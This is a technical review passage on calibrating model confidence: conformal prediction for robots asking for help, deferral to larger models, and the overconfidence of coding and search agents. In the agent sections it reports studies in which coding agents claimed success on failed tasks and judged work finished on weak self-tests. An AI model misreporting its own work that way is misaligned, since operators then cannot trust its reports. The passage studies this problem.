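*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the standard historical study of calibration under increasing noise. It tested image classifiers trained on clean photographs against 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. Accuracy fell as the corruption grew, and confidence did not fall enough to match. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the corruptions.

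| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, worked well under mild corruption but lost much of its effect as the corruption grew. Ensembles performed best on the corrupted images, and five networks gave most of the gain. Doubling the number of filters in a single network didn't help under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensembles' advantage doesn't come simply from having more parameters.

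Ovadia and colleagues randomly replaced categories in a dataset of advertising clicks and found that temperature scaling made calibration worse. The median ECE was 0.113 with temperature scaling and 0.097 without it. They also found that most of the deterioration in the Brier score came from its reliability term, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, though the ensemble also lost resolution faster than the other methods.

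The near-identical decisions that Gaus and colleagues found don't contradict this, because the comparison had each gate act on the same share of cases, which removes any difference in overall confidence. A gate with a fixed threshold does depend on overall confidence. If one network stays confident under blur while an ensemble becomes less sure, their gates will act on different shares of cases, even if they rank the cases identically.

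Noise can also damage the ranking of predictions by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that, on CIFAR-10 images, gates fell further below the best possible accuracy as the corruption became more severe. Part of that shortfall would appear even if the ranking were just as good, because a less accurate model makes more errors for the gate to filter out.

### Success estimates for robot policies

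*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model will complete a whole task. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The method measures how similar the model's internal state is to those in successful demonstrations.

It does so by training a small network to predict random values of +1 and −1 assigned to each moment of those demonstrations. The values have no pattern, so for a situation that occurs n times, the best prediction is their average, whose mean square is about 1/n. An output far from zero therefore indicates an unfamiliar situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after a lift. Platt scaling, fitted on runs with known outcomes, converts the result into a probability of success.

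On the standard tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, a constant forecast of the average success rate had an ECE of 0.017, compared with 0.062 for VLAConf. But VLAConf had an AUROC of 0.876 for detecting failures, while the constant forecast had 0.5.

Huang and colleagues then changed the scenes for two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which had succeeded in about 78% and 91% of standard runs. The last two columns compare Brier scores for forecasts made before π0.5 moves. The constant forecast is the success rate under each change, which is known only after the runs.

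| Change | OpenVLA-OFT success | π0.5 success | VLAConf | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 35% | 96% | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Layout | 50% | 80% | 0.163 | 0.161 |
| Camera | 3% | 16% | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Sensor noise | 17% | 21% | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Altered lighting hardly hurt π0.5, but the camera changes severely hurt both policies. *RoboLab* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulation, where success stayed between 90% and 100% across lighting changes but depended critically on the wrist camera's position. On a physical robot arm, *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports that an 11.5x drop in room light barely darkened the recorded images. The size of a change in the room is therefore a poor measure of how much noise reaches the predictor.

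Before the robot moved, VLAConf was no better than the constant forecast under any of these changes. Halfway through a run it appeared much better, with a Brier score of 0.046 for π0.5 under sensor noise. For OpenVLA-OFT its score was 0.023, compared with 0.143 for a method that averages the probabilities of the chosen actions over several wordings of the instruction (Zollo and Zemel, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*).

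The halfway results are hard to apply to a working robot for two reasons. Huang and colleagues refitted the Platt scaling on labelled runs from each shifted set of tasks, so the low scores don't show that a correction fitted on clean data would still work on those tasks. They also defined "halfway" in successful runs by when the robot first succeeded, and nobody knows that time during a live run. If failed runs last until the time limit, their halfway point comes later, and a score that uses the step number may partly detect that difference.

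The physical tests were less encouraging. Over 151 runs, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.053 for placing a cup, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's observed success rate would have scored better on all three, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250.

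## Robots that ask for help

A robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) had the robot list every action that could plausibly be right. The robot acts if the list contains only one action and asks a person to choose if it contains several.

The system, KnowNo, builds the list with split conformal prediction, which uses confidence scores to form a set of options that contains the right one with a chosen probability. "Split" means that the designers set the cutoff for these scores using cases they kept out of training.

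### How the cutoff works

KnowNo uses a language model to propose four possible actions, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". It gives the model a multiple-choice question about which option is right and scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its letter.

To set the cutoff, the designers collect N held-out cases and record the score that the right action received in each. For a target error rate ε, the cutoff is the k-th highest of these scores, where

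k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 19 cases and a target error of 0.1, k is 18, so the cutoff is the second-lowest score. If the two lowest scores are 0.08 and 0.22, the cutoff is 0.22.

| Instruction | Scores of the five options | Options that survive | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.55, 0.30, 0.09, 0.04, 0.02 | 2 | Asks |
| "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" | 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 | 1 | Acts |

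The set contains the right action with probability at least 1 − ε if the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The right action's score in the new case is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks among the old and new scores. The set omits the right action only if that score is one of the two lowest, which has probability 2/20, or 0.1. This argument doesn't require the language model's scores to be calibrated.

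The 10% error rate is an average over all the held-out samples the designers might have drawn. With 19 cases, the true error rate of a particular cutoff typically differs from 10% by six or seven points. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter cutoff, so that 99% of such samples would give at least the promised success rate. To promise 85% success, they had to aim for about 89%.

Steps within one task aren't exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats the whole task as a single case and gives it the lowest score among its correct actions. If the correct actions in a three-step task scored 0.7, 0.5 and 0.24, the task's score is 0.24. The robot then applies one cutoff at every step, and the guarantee covers the complete plan.

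### The robot trials

In the first trial, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences. In the second, a mobile robot followed instructions in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their total score reaches a fixed level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level so that Simple Set would match KnowNo's rate of correct plans in simulation.

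| Trial and method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Steps with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | – | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | – | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with less help than Simple Set needed. The kitchen robot still completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover failures to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the text given to the model describes the scene accurately.

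The trials used Google's PaLM-2L. Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5 and no robot, and found that this model was biased towards options D and E regardless of their content. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%. Poor scores therefore took up more of the person's time without lowering set coverage.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced the number of questions by fine-tuning the planner. The method penalises any wrong action that scores above the cutoff when the right action also does, and it recomputes the cutoff during training because fine-tuning changes the scores. In a simulated grid world with a target of 95%, the help rate was 9.7%, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Set coverage was 98.7% with both methods.

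### When new cases differ from old ones

Suppose the robot moves to a household whose members give vaguer instructions, and the right action now scores below 0.22 in 30% of cases. The set then omits the right action 30% of the time, although the target is still 10%. If the set contains only a wrong action, the robot carries it out without asking.

A shift doesn't always cause such a failure. Wang and colleagues kept their old cutoff and tested the planner on 80 missions with a smaller grid and new objects. Coverage was 98.1%, and the help rate was only 6%. But the guarantee no longer applied, so the cutoff could still fail after a different change.

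The robot can also cause the shift itself. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that keeps a safe distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. The right distance depends on how the pedestrian moves, which depends on how the car drives. If engineers calibrate the distance and then change the car's plan to use it, the pedestrian may react differently, and the calibration may no longer hold.

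They recalibrate after each round of driving and add a margin for the next change of plan. If pedestrians stayed within 1.2 metres of their predicted paths under the current plan, and the new plan can move them by at most another 0.3 metres, the car allows for 1.5 metres. The method requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react, which may be hard to establish. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to groups of agents, whose behaviour can change whenever they update their safety margins.

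### Adjusting the error level after each case

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeable cases. Their method replaces the fixed error rate with a working error level, α_t, and updates it after each case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a miss lowers the working level by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. A success raises it by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so nine successes offset one miss.

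A lower working level produces larger sets. In the example with 19 held-out cases, one miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.055. KnowNo's formula then gives k = 19, and the cutoff falls from 0.22 to 0.08. The instruction about the plastic bowl now leaves two options in the set, scored 0.80 and 0.12, so the robot asks for help. A second miss in a row lowers the level to 0.01, and k becomes 20. There are only 19 scores, so the set includes every option until eight successes bring the level back to 0.05.

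The long-run guarantee follows from limits on the working level. Below 0, the set contains everything and cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1, the set is empty and always misses, so the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each miss beyond the target rate pushes it down and each missing miss pushes it up, so the two must nearly balance. After T cases, the gap between the observed error rate and the target is at most

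(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, the bound after T cases is 0.95 / (0.05T) = 19/T. The error rate can therefore differ from 10% by at most 19 percentage points after 100 cases and 1.9 points after 1,000. Like the results on worst-case calibration, the bound requires no assumption about the sequence of cases. It holds even if the operators retrain the predictor after every case.

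### Right on average, wrong for long stretches

The bound limits the total number of misses but not when they occur. Suppose the robot starts with 180 easy cases and every set contains the right action. The working level rises by 180 × 0.005 = 0.9, from 0.1 to 1.0, and the sets shrink. The instructions then become harder, and the next 20 sets all miss the right action. Each miss lowers the level by 0.045, so the 20 misses together bring it back to 0.1. The robot has now missed in 20 of 200 cases, which is exactly the target rate.

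This sequence is extreme, but Gibbs and Candès saw milder swings in real data when they predicted how much stock prices would fluctuate, using a step of 0.005 and a target coverage of 90%. When they measured each forecast's error relative to the predicted fluctuation, coverage over 500-day windows stayed about as close to 90% as it would with independent random errors. A fixed error level did much worse on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But when they measured absolute errors, the adaptive method's coverage also swung widely.

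A larger step lets the method react faster but makes the size of the sets less stable. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a method that adapts to shifts of unknown size and limits how far the working level strays from the ideal one over shorter periods. Their earlier analysis of short periods assumed that the size of the shift was known and that nobody refitted the model. The newer analysis drops both assumptions but still requires the error rate to change smoothly with the working level.

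Even matching the target coverage exactly in every stretch wouldn't be enough to make the sets useful. For example, a method could achieve a 10% error rate by ignoring the instruction and listing every option nine times out of ten and no options the tenth time.

### Learning from an expert who answers only sometimes

Adaptive conformal inference requires feedback after every case on whether the set contained the right answer. A robot that acts without asking may never get that feedback. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem for robots that learn by copying an expert. Its system, ConformalDAgger, predicts a movement and puts an interval around it. The wider the interval, the more likely the robot is to ask the expert what to do. The expert also intervenes at random on some steps. Between episodes, the robot retrains on all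 the answers it has received.

The interval's width depends on a number q, which the robot updates only when it sees the expert's movement:

q_{t+1} = q_t + (γ_t / p_t)(err_t − α) × obs_t.

Here p_t is the chance that the robot sees the answer, and obs_t is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The sign is the reverse of that in Gibbs and Candès's rule because q controls the width directly, so a miss has to raise q. Dividing by p_t makes up for the answers the robot doesn't see. With a target error of 0.1, a step of 0.05 cm and a 20% chance of an answer, an observed miss raises q by 0.225 cm. Since the robot observes only a fifth of its misses, the average increase per miss is 0.045 cm, the same as if it saw every answer.

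For a constant step, Zhao and colleagues' bound on the gap between the observed and target error rates is

(B + γ / p) / (γT),

where B is the largest possible prediction error and p is the smallest chance of an answer. They state it for every individual run, but that cannot be right. In an unlucky run with no answers, q never changes, and an interval that starts too narrow can miss every time. Their proof averages over whether answers arrive, so it supports a bound on the average error rate across possible runs.

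The bound is also loose over a single episode, and the robot resets q at the start of each one. Episodes in the simulated task last at most 200 steps. If B is 1 cm and the other values are as above, the bound is still 12.5 percentage points after 200 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robot deployments are finite and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful in practice.

### Experiments with a changing expert

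In the simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to the expert's preferred place, and the expert changed that place at episode 5. The share of steps on which the expert intervened rose from about 20% to 60%. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues ran EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot asks for help when three copies of the policy disagree and a separate classifier predicts a large deviation from the expert. With EnsembleDAgger, the intervention share stayed near 30%. The three copies had all learned from the old demonstrations, so they could agree on a destination that the expert no longer wanted.

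When the expert switched to a new destination, ConformalDAgger's intervals missed the expert's movement on at most 40% of steps, and the rate later settled at 20%. EnsembleDAgger's miss rate reached 100% and later settled at 40%. ConformalDAgger's final rate was still above the 10% target that Zhao and colleagues used in their other experiments, but the expert's extra answers helped the robot learn the new destination faster. The two methods performed similarly when the expert never changed, or when only the robot's starting position did.

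Zhao and colleagues also tested a robot arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. The arm first learned from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, and then the expert switched to a zigzag. With ConformalDAgger, the robot asked for much more help after the switch, and once retrained it made a clearer zigzag than it did with EnsembleDAgger.

The results depend on the threshold, the interval width at which the robot asks for help. In the simulation, a robot with a low threshold asked on 70% to 80% of steps before anything had changed. With a very high threshold, it depended on the expert's random interventions.

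Two papers study stricter limits on feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), the learner sees the right answer only if its prediction set contained that answer. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that can either output a set or ask for the answer, but never both, so it never learns whether any set it used contained the right answer.

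Over T cases, the algorithm by Skalse and colleagues asks for help at random in a fraction T^(−1/3) of them, which is 100 questions in 1,000 cases or 10,000 in a million. Each answer shows how every possible cutoff would have performed on that case, so the algorithm can compare them. Expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by an amount that shrinks at the same rate, even though the algorithm counts each question as a miss. Skalse and colleagues also proved that choosing when to ask, for example by asking more when uncertain, cannot improve this worst-case guarantee. Their proofs assume that the sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so they do not cover a robot whose actions affect what it meets next.

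### Deferring hard steps to a larger model

An agent can also ask a larger model for help. In *ReDAct*, a small model does this when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The main uncertainty score is perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of the chosen action were on average. Unlike KnowNo's cutoff, this threshold doesn't guarantee an error rate.

The designers set the threshold using 100 episodes in which the small model took every step, aiming for an average of 5 calls to the large model per episode. But once the large model takes a step, the small model continues from a different situation, and its later uncertainty changes. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the agent made only 2.9 to 3.7 calls per episode, depending on the models and the uncertainty score.

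Shorter episodes are probably the main cause of the gap, although *ReDAct* attributes it to this shift in uncertainty. Random deferral, which hands each step to the large model with a fixed probability, was also set to make 5 calls but made only 2.7 to 3.7. This rule doesn't use uncertainty, so the episodes must have been shorter than those used to set the probability. The large model may have finished tasks sooner, or the test tasks may have been easier.

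The next table gives results for 400 ALFWorld episodes with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one.

| Who chooses the actions | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9 |
| Small model, with random steps deferred | 77.0% | $14 |
| Small model, with uncertain steps deferred | 80.8% | $16 |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45 |

Deferring uncertain steps to the large model matched its success rate at about a third of the cost. Deferring random steps achieved most of that gain, and the 3.8-point difference between the two methods, taken alone, could be due to chance. *ReDAct* reports that uncertainty-based deferral did better in every combination of models and tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. On MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles, the same pair of models succeeded 95% of the time with deferral, compared with 99% for the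 large model alone.

On ALFWorld, most calls for help came late in an episode, because the small model became less certain as it went further down a wrong path. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) proposes a threshold that varies with time. The small model can hand over while it is still reasoning, based on an estimate of its chance of success learned from labelled runs. The proof that such a threshold is optimal assumes that the warning signals are independent of one another given whether the model will succeed, which may not hold for successive signals from one line of reasoning.

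*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) criticises ReDAct's threshold as heuristic. Its own method jointly sets a rule for when to stop reasoning and a rule for when to defer, and gives a statistical guarantee for the combination.

Language models can also decide when to hand over a case without an explicit threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) inferred the confidence level at which different models do so. The levels for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differed by 38 percentage points, and those for a small and a large Qwen3.5 model by 25. Replacing a model with another from the same family may therefore change how often the agent asks for help. Telling the models the penalties for errors and handovers, and giving them more time to reason, brought their decisions close to the best possible.

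## Language-model agents with search and coding tools

A language-model agent that searches the web or edits code can produce a fluent answer or a tidy patch with no sign that it is wrong, whereas a robot that drops an item usually gets evidence of the mistake at once. The gate then often relies on the model's own estimate of success, a number from 0 to 100. The reliability of that number depends partly on the feedback the agent's tools provide.

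### Search and code execution

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared search, which returns text that may not contain the answer, with a code interpreter, which runs the agent's program and returns a result or an error. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, under three conditions: without tools, with a prompt offering a tool, and after reinforcement learning had taught it to use the tool. The search agents answered factual questions from NQ and HotpotQA, and the coding agents worked on mathematics problems from the AIME competitions and the MATH-500 collection.

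Each cell gives the model's average confidence in its wrong answers, followed by its accuracy on the whole set.

| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 0.88, 15.5% | 0.90, 34.3% | 0.95, 43.1% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.86, 18.7% | 0.91, 22.4% | 0.97, 27.4% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.97, 12.2% | 0.92, 4.4% | 0.87, 18.2% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.97, 15.7% | 0.90, 5.8% | 0.88, 19.8% |
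| MATH-500 | Code | 0.97, 63.4% | 0.91, 48.6% | 0.89, 77.0% |

The confidence figures compare the three versions on the same questions, those that all three got wrong. Search raised confidence in wrong answers, and code execution lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback from each tool. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The agent may then treat the search itself as sufficient checking, especially when the retrieved text shares words with the question.

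The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because it didn't test the search agents on mathematics or the coding agents on trivia. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at 0.97, which left little room for it to rise. Even with code execution, the model's confidence in its wrong answers was at least 0.87.

Confidence in wrong answers is also different from calibration, which depends on how often the model is right, and search made it right more often. If the model without tools was about as confident on all NQ questions as on those in the table, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. The trained search agent's ECE was 53 points. So on NQ, search made individual errors harder to spot but probably narrowed the overall gap. On HotpotQA, the same calculation gives 67 points without tools and 70 with search.

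Code execution helps only with the errors it can detect. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. Malformed requests produced errors, but the software accepted poor choices and policy violations. The agents almost always reported success.

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran GPT-5 five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, but only 44% of the patches passed the project's tests. On 19 tasks, all five patches failed. The patches for each of these tasks were much more alike than those for tasks with mixed results, so an operator who took agreement between runs as a sign of confidence would have trusted some of these failed patches.

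### Training a search agent to report its confidence

Xuan and colleagues next trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, answer a question and report a confidence q. One possible reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ times the Brier score. When λ is 1, an answer with q = 0 earns 0 whether it is right or wrong, so a model can answer badly without penalty by reporting zero confidence.

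Their alternative, the margin-separated calibration reward, keeps the two outcomes apart:

- a right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), which is at least 1;
- a wrong answer earns −β₂q², which is at most 0.

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p)). This equals p only when β₁ = β₂, and a β₁ larger than β₂ would reward overconfidence. With both set to β, the reward is a rescaled version of the Brier reward with λ = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1.

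The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The training questions came from NQ and HotpotQA, so SimpleQA-verified, another set of factual questions, tests the method on unfamiliar data.

| Reward | NQ accuracy | NQ ECE | NQ AUROC | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
| Brier, λ = 1 | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
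| Brier, λ = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| Margin-separated | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

With λ = 1, the model became well calibrated largely because it got more questions wrong and gave those answers low confidence. The margin-separated reward preserved accuracy and cut ECE on the unfamiliar questions by 68%, but the model was still overconfident by about 30 points on NQ.

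Xuan and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, which lowered ECE on NQ only from 0.528 to 0.500. They set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it, so the comparison is weak. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that training improved the model's judgement, since rescaling the confidence can't change the ranking.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the agents with live web search through a commercial service. They report that the trained agents stayed better calibrated than agents rewarded only for correctness, with nearly the same accuracy. Live results are noisier than a fixed copy of Wikipedia, but they made these questions easier. The 3-billion-parameter model answered 76.2% correctly with web search and 36.6% with the local copy. The test therefore shows that the training carries over to a different search tool, but not whether it holds up when the evidence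 gets worse.

The same reward lowered a coding agent's ECE from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but ECE remained high on the harder AIME 2024 problems, falling from 0.692 to 0.573.

### Forecasts before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three frontier models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. On average, a successful solution changed 107 lines in four files. For each task, one copy of a model wrote a patch, and other copies, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success.

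| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the finished patch didn't help the judges tell successes from failures. AUROC for the three models was 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 before the work, and fell to 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55 after it, but 100 tasks are too few to establish the drop for any one model. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the task's difficulty. In one case, a judge gave a 45% chance of success before the work because the agent would need to know an exact browser setting. The judge raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking patch, but the patch failed.

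Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when the agent was 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through its steps. Average confidence fell from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. But the drops were similar on tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed, and Claude's was slightly larger on the successes.

This fall in confidence can make calibration look better without adding useful information. As Claude's average estimate fell, it passed the true success rate of 27%. Halfway through, its ECE was 0.19, lower than after any review of the finished patch, but its AUROC was only 0.52. An operator who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped runs that would have succeeded almost as often as runs that would have failed.

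*Last Step Matters* (2026) also found overconfidence in long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% and the success rate was 31%. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%, and ECE had dropped from 0.46 to 0.34. Early confidence was again a weak predictor of failure.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

The last column of the table comes from judges instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate. One task required a new field in a library catalogue's search results, and the patch failed. The ordinary judge had seen a plausible one-line addition and given it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding judge gave it 25% after finding that a later function would still leave the field out.

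This instruction cut ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lowering every estimate would also have improved ECE, because most patches failed. GPT seems to have done only that. Its estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, and its AUROC didn't improve. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude by 8 and 16. Their AUROCs rose to 0.57 and 0.64, though differences of this size could be due to chance.

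A vote among different models would not have solved the problem. When predicting success or failure before work began, all three models agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. With the bug-finding instruction, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those.

### What Platt scaling can and can't fix

For GPT, applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviewer's estimates reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the scaling preserved the order of the estimates.

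After such a correction, most estimates would lie close to the average success rate. If the reviewer's scores for good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, then with an AUROC of 0.58 and a success rate of 35%, about 95% of the corrected estimates would fall between 23% and 48%. A gate that accepts patches with estimates above 90%, or even above 50%, would send almost all patches to a person. That would prevent the losses from accepting bad patches at 73% confidence, but the estimates would give the person little help in deciding which patches to read first.

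Kaddour and colleagues mention no separate test tasks, so the figure of 0.01 doesn't show how well the correction would work on new tasks. Platt scaling makes the average estimate equal the success rate on the tasks used to fit it, which pushes ECE towards zero on those tasks. On 100 new tasks with a true success rate of 35%, the observed rate would typically differ from 35% by about 4 points by chance alone. A change in the agent or the difficulty of its tasks would add to the error.

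### Newer coding agents

Newer models write better code, but their judgement of finished work can still be poor. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests, each building on the code the agent had left after the previous one. When models had to accept or reject a finished implementation, they were right 53% of the time. The study measured verdicts, not probabilities, so this result concerns discrimination more than calibration.

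The agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an undetected mistake. After each failed request, the agents received one outside message that verification had failed and had one attempt at repair, which raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. This fits Xuan and colleagues' explanation, since an agent benefits from feedback on what it got wrong, and its own tests may be based on the same misunderstanding of the request.

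### Combining confidence over many steps

An agent may report a confidence at every step, but the gate uses one number for the whole task. If every step must be right, the chance of success is the product of each step's chance of being right given that all earlier steps were right. In the coding chains, the agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. If that rate held for all 20 requests in a chain, they would complete 36% of chains (0.95^20). This is close to the 39% of chains in which they got every request right without breaking earlier work.

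Multiplying step confidences is less suitable when an agent can recover from mistakes. The code passed all the tests at the end of 51% of chains, because later work sometimes repaired earlier errors. Multiplication also magnifies small errors in confidence. With 95% confidence in each of twenty steps, the estimated chance that all succeed is 36%, but if the true rate is 90% per step, the chance is only 12%.

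Multiplying an agent's per-step confidences can rank its runs well even when those confidences carry no information. Suppose an agent reports 0.9 at every step of every task. A 10-step run gets a score of 0.35 and a 30-step run gets 0.04. If the agent's successful runs tend to be much shorter than its failed ones, the product separates successes from failures well.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested this by replacing real confidences with random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent, based on GPT-5.1, attempted 100 household tasks in ALFWorld.

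| Score for the whole run | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average of the reported confidences | 0.645 |
| Confidence at the last step | 0.849 |
| Product of the reported confidences | 0.909 |
| Product of random numbers | 0.916 |
| 1 divided by the number of steps | 0.957 |

The product's high AUROC therefore came mainly from the number of steps in the run. The effect was weaker on an online shopping benchmark and nearly absent on REAL, a set of simulated websites, where both the product and the random numbers ranked runs little better than guessing.

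For a run of T steps, Matsnev's formula takes the T-th root of the product, which would remove most of the effect of length. But the published figures fit a product without the root. The random scores had an ECE of 0.565 on tasks where the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time, so nearly all of the scores must have been close to zero. With the root, they would have averaged about 0.4.

Length can be a useful warning sign, but an operator can read it from a step counter. It is also less useful during a run, when nobody knows how many steps remain. A gate that stops the agent once the product falls below a fixed threshold would eventually stop every long task, including ones that are going well.

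### Calibration from the whole trajectory

An engineer can use past runs to learn how to combine the steps, instead of choosing one method. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) do this with Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which uses the probabilities that the language model assigned to the words it wrote, not the confidence it reported.

The method turns each run into 48 numbers. They describe how the probabilities changed from step to step, how much they varied within a step, what they were at the start and end, and how long the run was. Logistic regression, a weighted sum converted to a probability, then estimates the chance of success. In tests with 100 to 400 runs, this simple model gave more stable results than neural networks trained on the same task. The table gives results for a version that sets many of the weights to zero.

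| Benchmark | Reported confidence, ECE | Holistic method, ECE | Reported confidence, AUROC | Holistic method, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The largest fall in ECE, on the very hard questions of HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), is the least informative. When forecasts hardly vary, the Brier score is roughly the squared calibration gap plus r(1 − r), where r is the success rate. The baseline methods' published scores imply that the agent answered about 10% of these questions correctly. A constant forecast of 10% would have a Brier score of 0.09, the same as the holistic method's. Temperature scaling did badly on HLE, with an ECE of 0.436, because it can lower a confidence of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, and the success rate was far lower. On SimpleQA and GPQA, the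 holistic method's higher AUROCs show that it also learned to separate successes from failures.

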